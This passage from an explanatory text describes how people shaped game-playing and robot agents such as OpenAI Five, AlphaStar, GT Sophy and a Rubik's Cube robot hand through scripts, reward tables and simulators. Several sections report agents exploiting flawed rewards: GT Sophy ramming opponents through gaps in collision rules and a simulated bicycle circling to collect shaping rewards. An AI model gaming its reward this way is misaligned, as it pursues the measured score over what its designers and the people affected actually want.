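*GAVEL* (2024), which describes a program that generates games with the help of a language model, acknowledges that game quality is "inherently subjective" but that a search needs a score it can calculate. The program gives −3 to a game that does not run as code and −2 to one that lacks moves or pieces. It has computer players play each remaining game ten times and measures things like balance and how much of the board they use. The best possible score is 1. The search found 62 games of types absent from Ludii's collection, but only 29 met the minimum standards. Working rules are evidently not enough to make a game worthwhile, which supports the idea that people filtered the traditional games heavily.

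### How little a set of rules may reveal

A learner may still be unable to work out what the filter was. The rules of Go fit on a page, which limits how much information they can contain about anyone. If komi could be any of the 16 values from 0.5 to 15.5 that end in a half, its value provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Most of that information is about the board and the scoring, which largely determine the fair value.

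Makers with many other purposes could have chosen the same rules. An engineer who wanted computers to finish their games would add a limit on length, as the AlphaGo Zero team did. Balance also helps self-play, as backgammon's dice do. If Black won 99% of games, a result would carry only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both sides win equally often. So a learner could not infer from its game's balance whether the makers enjoyed suspense or wanted to train a program.

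Historians can infer something about chess players from the fifty-move rule because they know about the limits of 24, 60 and 70 moves, the 517-move ending and the exception for correspondence chess. AlphaZero received only the final rule, and it was trained to predict moves and results, not to explain why the rule exists.

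## OpenAI Five: scripts and hand-made abstractions in a Dota 2 agent

The rules of the video game Dota 2 take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far more than those of chess or Go. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, which had learned by self-play, beat OG, the game's world champions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe what they supplied to the system. Their list is much longer than AlphaZero's and includes thousands of hand-picked measurements, a table of rewards and several scripts that made decisions for the agent.

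### The game and the training

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the *ancient*, the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls a *hero* with its own abilities. Weak units called *creeps*, which no player controls, constantly march towards the enemy base along three *lanes*. Heroes collect gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game takes about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per hero in that time.

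Five copies of one neural network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network predicted, and limits how much the policy can change in each update. The agent did not use tree search. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, so that it could still beat strategies its latest version had stopped using. According to OpenAI (2019), it trained on about 45,000 years of play in ten months.

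OpenAI Five began with random parameters, although the company could have started from human play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), which describes an earlier program for one-against-one games, mentions a collection of 5.8 million expert games and suggests imitation as a place to start. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data", but note one exception in a footnote. During training, a script sometimes added an item to a hero's shopping list, chosen according to how often people buy it for that hero.

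### Numbers instead of pixels

OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step instead of an image of the screen. They included the position, facing direction, attack damage and recent health of each of up to 189 units. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed.

A player would have to work out some of these numbers, such as the time until a projectile arrives or whether a certain enemy is attacking. The team wrote code to estimate a few that are not directly visible. Like the inputs that Wu added to KataGo, these numbers help the learner notice things that matter without specifying which situations are good.

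Leaving an input out of the encoding can affect what an agent learns. Until mid-2018, the agent could not observe where one hero's shrapnel was falling, which people see on the screen. OpenAI (2018) reported in its first announcement of the system that the agent learned to walk out of these areas, because its health was dropping, but not to avoid entering them.

### Actions, heroes and items

Each action consisted of a main choice, such as moving, attacking or using an ability, and up to three details: a target unit, a position on a small grid and a short delay. With at most 30 main choices, 4 delays, 189 targets and 81 positions, this gives

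30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

combinations. Most of them are invalid at any given moment. Hand-written filters removed many useless choices, such as abilities that were still recharging, and in the games against OG a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions available on average.

The team also adjusted this encoding after watching the agent play. Heroes can place *wards*, items that reveal part of the map. An early network used the same output to decide where to walk and where to put a ward, and it often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. In its report on an August match, OpenAI (2018) explained that the team split this output into two copies that could learn separately. The agent never learned to use another of the team's provisions, the delay, and acting immediately worked better.

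OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team banned items that let a player control several units at once. The team tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the agent did not learn to play the new ones at a professional level in time for the match against OG. In a smaller experiment, a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%, so the restriction may have been mostly due to limited training time.

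Another restriction changed how the agent played. A team normally shares one *courier*, a vulnerable unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes, but in earlier matches every hero had its own invulnerable courier. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the constant deliveries of healing items led the agent to develop its high-pressure style, because its heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have to retreat. The style therefore came partly from a rule that the developers had changed for convenience.

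### What the agent learned and what people scripted

Item purchases, ability choices and courier control were all still scripted when OpenAI Five beat OG:

| Decision | How the final system made it |
|---|---|
| Moving, fighting, using abilities and items | Learned |
| Paying to revive a dead hero at once (*buyback*) | Learned; scripted until December 2018 |
| Buying items | Fixed list for each hero; a script replaced used-up items until a certain time in the game |
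| Improving abilities | Fixed order for each hero |
| Choosing which six items to keep ready for use | A rule that kept roughly the most valuable ones |
| Controlling the courier | Hand-written rules |
| Choosing heroes before the game | Hand-written search using the network's predicted chance of winning |

The shopping lists contain expert knowledge about strategy. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, who writes under the name Tortedelini, for Dota 2 guides and item builds. The script also copied a convention of human teams, in which the poorest hero usually buys shared items such as wards. It assigned these purchases to the hero that the network predicted would finish the game with the least wealth.

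Some of the human knowledge in the 1v1 program came directly from an opponent. In August 2017 the professional player Pajkatt beat the program by buying an unusual item, a magic wand, early in the game. OpenAI added this purchase to the list for training, and described its method as self-play combined with small amounts of "coaching".

### Randomised training games

In March 2017 an early agent defeated scripted programs but played poorly against people. OpenAI then varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started to beat human players. The final system also trained with random teams of heroes and with variations on the fixed item lists.

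Two of the variations drew on an understanding of good strategy. One involved Roshan, a powerful creature that drops valuable items when it dies. Agents learned to avoid Roshan while they were weak and never tried fighting it again once they were strong enough. The team therefore set its health at random between zero and the normal value, so that some agents could kill it early in training.

The agents also tended to fight as a group of five in one lane, which left the gold in the other lanes uncollected. To discourage this, the team assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later trained agents without this rule and found that it had provided little benefit.

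### The reward table

OpenAI Five received rewards throughout the game. The table gives all of them. "Team" means that every hero on the team received the reward, and "hero" means that only the hero concerned did:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Own hero dies | −1 | Hero |
| Own courier dies | −2 | Team |
| Experience, per point | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
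| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (energy for abilities), as a share of the maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Striking the final blow on a creep (*last hit*) | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly creep so that the enemy cannot (*deny*) | 0.15 | Hero |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item from Roshan | 5 | Team |
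| Change in the ancient's health, as a share of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger "mega" creeps | 4 | Team |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Hero |

Killing an enemy hero carried a negative reward because it also brought so much gold and experience that the total reward would otherwise have been too high. Last hits, which were worth about 0.4 in total, carried a negative reward for the same reason.

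Changes in health did not count equally. A hero with a fraction x of its full health had a health score of

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2.

At half health the formula gives about 0.72. With the weight of 2, losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by 0.56, and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44. The formula, which the team set once and never tuned, reflects the judgement that damage matters more to a hero already low on health.

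The team also adjusted the rewards. It subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because stronger heroes collect rewards faster late in the game. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was therefore worth 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3, well below the 5 for winning.

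The third rule was "team spirit", a number τ from 0 to 1 that set how much the heroes shared their rewards. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value makes it easier for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped, while a high value matches the real aim of winning as a team.

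Team members chose the rewards at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with Dota 2, and changed them only slightly later. OpenAI described most of them as figures that people track to judge how well they are doing. These rewards concern success in the game, unlike the rewards for manners and style that designers have given some racing and walking agents.

### How much the extra rewards helped

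Adding intermediate rewards, or *reward shaping*, can change what an agent tries to achieve. A known way to avoid this is to give each state s a score Φ(s) and reward the agent for moving from s to s′ with

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Gains and losses then cancel out over time, and the best policy stays the same. Berner and colleagues followed this idea only loosely and noted that its guarantee did not apply. For example, a hero kept the reward for earning gold even if it later lost the gold.

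An accidental discovery suggests that the reward did not fully match the real goal of winning. A team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward was about the same for both agents.

OpenAI also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the final result. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG. On this scale, random play is 0 and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The agent learned much more slowly than one trained with the full table of rewards, and it played the early part of the game less well. In an earlier test in the 1v1 game, learning from wins and losses alone took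 about ten times as long and led to semi-professional strength.

An agent could therefore learn to play competently without the table, but the table greatly reduced the training needed. The experiments were too small to show whether rewarding only the final result could have produced a champion.

Players often stand in front of their own creeps to slow them down, a technique called creep blocking. OpenAI had trained its 1v1 program to do this separately, with a special reward, but this reward also proved unnecessary. A team member later left a 2v2 agent training during a vacation and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without that reward.

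### Replacing a script

Berner and colleagues replaced one script, which controlled buyback, with a learned version. At first, the network used buyback worse than the script did. When the team switched over all at once, the agent adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its general skill dropped. The team then gradually raised the share of training games using the learned version from 0% to 100%, and slowed the change whenever skill fell.

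This showed that learning could replace a script without a loss of skill, but not how much it improved on the script. A major update to Dota 2 came six days later, so the team's record of progress combines the effects of both changes.

After its defeats in August 2018, OpenAI wrote that it needed to remove the last scripted parts, but it later won with four of them still in place. Berner and colleagues thought that learned behaviour would eventually do better, but stopped removing scripts because the agent was already superhuman. They did not test the final agent without its scripts, so the contribution of the human-written shopping lists remains unknown.

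### Surgery and the run from scratch

Dota 2 and the agent's design changed too often for the team to restart training each time. It instead modified the trained network in more than twenty operations that it called *surgery*. The simplest kind added new inputs without changing the agent's behaviour. If a unit in the network calculated 2x₁ + 3x₂, the team could add an input x₃ with a weight of zero:

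2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0x₃.

A new input starts with a weight of zero, so the network's output is the same at first, and training can change the weight if the input is useful. Doubling the size of the network's memory was harder, because new parts that all started at zero would stay identical to each other. The team instead gave them small random values, chosen to be as large as possible without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.

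The developers also changed hyperparameters during training when progress slowed. Just before the matches in August 2018, they frantically changed the learning rate, a kind of search they later called "designing skyscrapers".

After the victory over OG, Berner and colleagues trained a new network, Rerun, from random parameters with the final environment and network design. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

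Rerun therefore didn't need the parameters accumulated over ten months of surgery, and the surgery had left the older agent weaker. But Rerun benefited from what people had learned in those months about observations, actions and hyperparameters, so Berner and colleagues said that starting with a run like it would have been impossible. Counting only Rerun's computation leaves out the experiments that produced its design.

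### Match results

| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2, lost 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | Won 1, lost 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Lost 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 3 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | Won 4 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | Won 3 |
| April 2019 | OG | Won 2 |

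OpenAI attributed the improvement after August 2018 mainly to eight times as much training computation. It then let the public play against the agent for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if we exclude the 3,140 wins in which the human players abandoned the game. The agent still had weaknesses that people could exploit. Canaan and colleagues mention one team that beat it ten times in a row.

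The agent often gave up its own safest lane to attack the enemy's safest lane, a strategy that professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. The commentator William "Blitz" Lee said he had learned it after eight years of play. The agent learned it without training on human games, but its rewards for towers and gold made success easier to recognise.

### AlphaStar and human replays

DeepMind's AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a different mix of human knowledge. It had no scripted parts and no rewards for kills or resources, but it first learned from 971,000 recorded games by human players in the top 22%, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

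The AlphaStar team argued that self-play alone would probably not discover enough strategies. For example, if an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose, so training will discourage it from building more. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The team also wanted AlphaStar to cope with strategies human opponents were likely to use.

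AlphaStar used the human games in three ways. It first learned to imitate them. During self-play, it received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. In some games, it also received a reward for following a particular person's strategy, summarized by the player's first 20 buildings and units and by what the player had made during the game.

Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions in shorter training runs on one map. Their Elo scale gives 0 to a program that never acts, 418 to the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent and 603 to its "Elite" opponent:

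| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

AlphaStar got most of its gain from reinforcement learning only when it had to stay close to human play. Without human games, it was weaker than the easiest opponent. This is strong evidence that human data helped AlphaStar's method, but it doesn't show that StarCraft II requires such data, because the test without human games did not replace them with anything like OpenAI Five's reward table or scripts. Berner and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI Five bought items from a script, while AlphaStar solved a similar problem by using statistics from human games to guide what it built.

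The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated players. The version that had only imitated people already ranked above 84%.

### Reaction times and cameras

Both companies also restricted their agents to make matches against people fairer. OpenAI Five had an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds in June 2018. OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds the next month and saw no change in how the agent played. The final system averaged 217 milliseconds, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. The delay arose because the system observed every fourth frame and carried out each decision four frames later, so it responded to an event after five to eight frames.

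Although OpenAI Five's average reaction time was similar to a person's, the contest was not equal, because the agent saw all available information at once, while a person has to click on units and move around the map. Canaan and colleagues quote an article that called such advantages "basically cheating". They also cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed that the agent interrupted spells and coordinated abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

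AlphaStar had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and could carry out at most 22 different actions in five seconds. It also had a processing delay of about 110 milliseconds and waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. Vinyals and colleagues worked out these limits with professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard. In December 2018, an earlier version without the camera restriction won all ten of its games against two professionals, but a prototype with a camera then lost to one of them.

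In tests, the camera and a stricter limit on actions both reduced AlphaStar's performance. Surprisingly, a looser limit also made it weaker, possibly because it spent more of its training on controlling individual units than on learning varied strategies. The limits affected what it learned as well as how fair its matches were.

AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can, but it did not seem to exploit this. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human games it had learned from. The imitating network is a human model in the simple sense that it predicts what a person would do, and the penalty kept AlphaStar close to those predictions throughout training. OpenAI Five had no such network and had trained only with copies of itself, but it could play alongside human teammates.

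## Racing cars and walking robots: rewards that state human preferences

OpenAI Five's rewards measured how well a team was doing in the game. In motor racing, drivers have to race fairly as well as try to win, and human judges called stewards penalise those who push others off the track. The designers of a racing agent therefore have to put people's ideas of fair driving into the reward.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that Sony AI trained to race in a realistic PlayStation game. It learned from scratch, without recordings of human driving.

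### The reward terms

Ten times a second, GT Sophy chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. It received measurements of its own car, the positions and movements of nearby cars, and points marking the track for about the next six seconds of driving. Its reward for each step was a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | What it measured | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off the track | Speed |
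| Off-track penalty | Time off the track × speed squared | Track limits |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Control |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How much the tyres slipped, and how far sideways | Control |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby car; negative if that car gained | Competition |
| Any-collision penalty | 1 for touching another car, whoever was at fault | Fair driving |
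| Rear-end penalty | Squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front | Fair driving |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | 1 for hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or for a collision in a curve unless the other car ran into the back of the agent | Fair driving |

The team set the weights by hand for each of three tracks. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, it left out the tyre-slip penalty and made the off-track penalty proportional to speed instead of speed squared. It used the unsporting-collision penalty only on that track.

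The first five terms mostly helped the agent drive fast and compete. Without the off-track penalty, its average lap time on the Maggiore track rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. When the team instead gave a fixed penalty for every step, the most direct way to reward a fast lap, the agent did not learn to complete the track. Rewarding progress alone was not enough for racing, because the agent could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent and never risking a pass. In team races where 19.5 points would be a tie, removing the passing bonus lowered the average score from 19.7 to 14.9.

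The collision terms have a different purpose. Ramming an opponent can help a driver win, so these terms penalise roughly what a steward would object to. The rear-end penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so it is 25 times as large for a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second as for one at 2.

### How stewards and test drivers changed the penalties

Wurman's team began with a single penalty for any collision and tested the agent against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking or giving way when opponents came close. With a very large penalty, it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

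The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. This was difficult because the racing rules are ambiguous and stewards take the context into account. The team had too few labelled collisions to train a program to assign blame, so the developers talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. With every version of these handwritten rules, the agent learned to hit other cars in ways that they did not cover. In a test about a week before the first public race, in July 2021, the agents rammed and blocked Polyphony's drivers. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify such agents from the event.

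The developers then combined the two approaches. They gave the agent a small penalty for every collision, which removed the loopholes, and larger penalties for the clearest cases of bad driving. The small penalty no longer made the agent timid, which Sony AI attributes to better driving skills and better training opponents.

Wurman and colleagues later retrained the agent without some or all of the collision penalties. It became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged these versions much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the agent's sportsmanship came from the penalties rather than from learning to drive well. The final formula still only roughly matches the stewards' judgement, because it also penalises the agent for collisions it could not have prevented.

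### Opponents, selection and race results

Self-play alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race people. If a human brakes a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would, the agent can hit the car from behind and get the blame. The team therefore trained it against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's own computer drivers. Agents that trained only against the game's drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars. The team ended up choosing the opponents by hand.

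A retired competitive player helped identify important situations for the agent to practise, such as passing on a long straight. Training left the developers with thousands of saved versions of the agent, some better at passing and others at difficult corners. A committee narrowed these down using test scores, plots and videos, and then considered test drivers' impressions.

In time trials in July 2021, GT Sophy beat three leading players, each on a different track. It also raced as a team of four against four of the best Japanese players, with double points at Sarthe:

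| Races | July 2021, GT Sophy–humans | October 2021, GT Sophy–humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

Most of the improvement came from changes outside the reward function. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes new practice situations, stronger training opponents and a deeper network that replaced two separate ones. In July, for example, one of the agents braked and let a human past, because its training opponents could rarely catch up once they fell behind. In October, the agents still received two penalties at Sarthe for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

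In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the team had used "plenty of human guidance" in the inputs, rewards, opponents and choice of the final version, which did not fit the idea of learning only from interaction with an environment. Wurman's team replied that human judgement was necessary because sportsmanship has no precise definition and because people drive differently from the agents used in training. The reply is convincing for the collision penalties and the choice of opponents, but it doesn't explain the tyre-slip penalty or the convenient encoding of the track, which would be just as useful to a car driving alone.

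Fair driving also depends on what an agent can perceive. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes an image-based agent that raced as well as GT Sophy but spent more time in contact with other cars. This was partly because GT Sophy received the other cars' exact positions, which helped it avoid collisions at the first corner.

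### A reward for walking

Rewards for walking robots often combine a task with penalties in a similar way. A simplified version of a typical formula is

r = T − aP − bJ − cF, where T = 1 − |v − v\*|/v\*.

The term T is highest when the robot's speed v matches the requested speed v\*. P is the robot's power use in watts, J is its average jerk (how quickly its acceleration changes, in m/s³) and F is the number of falls per second. The designer chooses the weights a, b and c.

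Suppose that the requested speed is 1 metre per second, a = 0.001 and c = 5, and that a robot could learn one of two made-up gaits:

| | Brisk trot | Smooth shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Power | 150 W | 100 W |
| Jerk | 20 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ |
| Falls | One in 100 seconds | One in 200 seconds |
| Reward per second if b = 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.665 |
| Reward per second if b = 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.625 |

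With the lower weight on jerk, the trot earns 1 − 0.15 − 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.76, which is more than the shuffle earns, but the shuffle earns more with the higher weight. Their rewards are equal when b is about 0.0083. The robot and the ground are the same in both cases, so the change in the better gait comes entirely from how much the designer cares about smoothness.

The speed term describes the task. The penalty for falls is partly about the task, since a fallen robot is not walking, and partly about safety. Its weight makes one fall cancel the reward for five seconds of perfect walking. The energy penalty reflects a practical concern about batteries, which do not run down in a simulator unless someone programs them to. Jerk can wear out motors, but people also tend to find smooth movement more pleasant to watch, so the jerk penalty may express safety, taste or both, and its formula would be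 the same in each case.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Some extra rewards help an agent learn without changing which behaviour is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which ones do this. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives an example of an extra reward that does change the best behaviour. A bicycle has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the last step into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. If future rewards count in full, riding back and forth forever gives more reward than reaching the goal.

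This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. The researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to subtract 3 for each step back. A round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, exactly as it did without the extra rewards. The extra rewards now have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which OpenAI Five's designers followed loosely. The score Φ(s) is called the *potential* of state s. Over n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to

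γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change except rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses such a change therefore needs to know more about the agent's environment.

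A potential therefore adds knowledge without adding a preference. In one test, a potential based on an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal made learning much faster. A bad estimate could slow learning and leave an agent with a poor policy if training stopped early, but it would not change which policy is best.

The energy penalty for a walking robot can't be a potential. If the robot steps forward and then back, it returns to the same state. Without discounting, a potential would add nothing over those two steps, but the robot has still used energy, so the penalty changes which gait is best. The same is true of GT Sophy's collision penalties.

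The passing bonus is a mixture. Let Φ be GT Sophy's lead over another car in metres. Within the distance limits that the team set, the bonus is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets has the form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The rest is a small reward at every step for being ahead. GT Sophy's γ was 0.9896, so a 10-metre lead added 0.104 per step before weighting. The agent could not gain by repeatedly dropping back and passing again, but the bonus did add a preference for being in front.

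*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler extra rewards, without the guarantee that they leave the best behaviour unchanged. This is often sensible, because designers may well want to change which gait is best. The resulting gait then partly reflects their preferences, even if the robot has never seen a person walk.

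### How designers choose rewards

Other developers also revise their rewards after watching the results, as GT Sophy's did. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that this process can *overfit* a reward function, so that it suits the learning algorithm and settings used during its design but works less well with others. They saw this both in computer experiments and when they observed experts designing rewards.

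The experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each situation. This can go wrong because the agent maximises the total reward over time. In the bicycle example, rewarding each step towards the goal gives the agent a positive total for a round trip, which makes no progress. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists extra rewards, trial and error, and discounting as separate ways a reward can come to differ from what its designer wants.

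A similar calculation can reveal a bad reward for driving. Suppose a designer gives a car 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 50 for a crash. Driving with one crash every 60 kilometres then earns more than staying parked, a ranking few people would accept. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites Knox's work on rewards for autonomous driving and Booth's study for the view that reward design is still largely manual trial and error and requires expertise in both the learning method and the task.

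### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over part of this work. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions as code. The system trains agents with these functions, keeps the best and prompts GPT-4 for improved versions. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in another, which involved skilled hand movements. However, *Eureka* needs a numerical measure of success to compare the agents, and sportsmanship has no such measure.

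Ma and colleagues replaced that measure with the judgement of another model. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round had five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the request and a list of the measurements available in the game, and writes ten reward functions.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds.
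3. The system trains an agent with each of these five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the agents in pairs, using driving data and video, and the system picks the best.
5. One of the researchers describes the best agent's faults, and GPT-4o uses this feedback in the next round.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for longer and tested it from last place against 19 of the game's own drivers. To count as well behaved, it had to spend no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five newly trained GT Sophy agents. They ran each version of the method ten times:

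| Version | Well-behaved agents | Agents that finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3 |
| Only one reward function per round | 8 | 1 |
| Feedback from a language model instead of a person | 3 | 1 |

Language models could therefore write a competitive reward, but a person's comments made the agents behave well much more reliably. The filter probably contributed little, because it became reliable only after about 100 comparisons and each run collected at most 40. Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 might need less correction.

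The experiment replaced only some of the human work behind GT Sophy. Ma's team kept GT Sophy's learning algorithm and settings, and worked to name and explain the game's measurements clearly for GPT-4o. The standard for good behaviour also came from agents trained with the reward that experts had refined.

The training used no driving demonstrations, but it did draw indirectly on human text, because both language models had learned from it. GPT-4o used its knowledge of racing and physics to turn the word "sportsmanship" into code. GPT-4.1's choices between agents matched those of people who knew the game 74% of the time, while these people agreed with each other 79% of the time. Human knowledge therefore entered through the reward and the selection of agents, and the driving network never processed any text.

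GPT-4o may have encountered GT Sophy's reward terms, which had been public since 2022, but it does not seem to have simply copied them. Its reward functions differed considerably from the expert version, even after the researchers adjusted the weights to make them as similar as possible. The functions closest to the expert version did not clearly produce better drivers (the correlation with finishing position was −0.18). But GPT-4o's functions were nearly all alike once the researchers adjusted their weights to match one another, so it had mostly written variations on a single idea of good racing.

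## A robot hand trained in simulation: the modelling choices in physics engines

GT Sophy raced in the same game it had trained in, so it did not matter whether the game's physics were accurate. Accuracy matters much more for a robot that trains in a simulator and then must work in the real world. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation and then used to operate a physical robot hand. The controller learned without recordings of people handling objects, but people had written the simulated world it learned in.

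### What the hand learned and what people programmed

The robot was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. About twelve times a second, a neural network with memory chose one of 11 possible changes in position for each joint. The network learned with the same algorithm as OpenAI Five, from roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed which faces to turn, so the network did not learn to solve the puzzle itself. The team broke each turn into two kinds of subgoal: flipping the cube to bring the required face to the top, and rotating the top face by 90 degrees. They did so because the hand could turn the top face far more easily than the others. The reward was the reduction in distance to the current subgoal, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the cube.

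People also programmed part of the perception, which was handled outside the controller, so the controller had to learn only how to move the fingers. A motion-capture system located the fingertips, and a second network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. In most experiments, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces. In a version that used only cameras, the team cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the network could estimate how far each face had turned. Hand-written code then combined the network's estimates over time.

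### What a physics engine decides

The simulator used MuJoCo, a *physics engine*, which is a program that calculates how objects move and collide. MuJoCo treats most objects as rigid bodies connected by joints, and it advances time in small steps. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, gives a standard rule for one step of length h:

vₜ₊ₕ = vₜ + h aₜ

qₜ₊ₕ = qₜ + h vₜ₊ₕ

Here q is the position, v the velocity and a the acceleration. The result depends slightly on the step length h. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a simulated stone drops 4.95 metres in the first second instead of the correct 4.91. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computation.

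MuJoCo also simplifies shapes when it checks for collisions. It replaces an irregular object with its *convex hull*, the smallest shape without hollows that contains it. A spoon therefore can't go inside a simulated mug unless someone builds the mug from several convex pieces.

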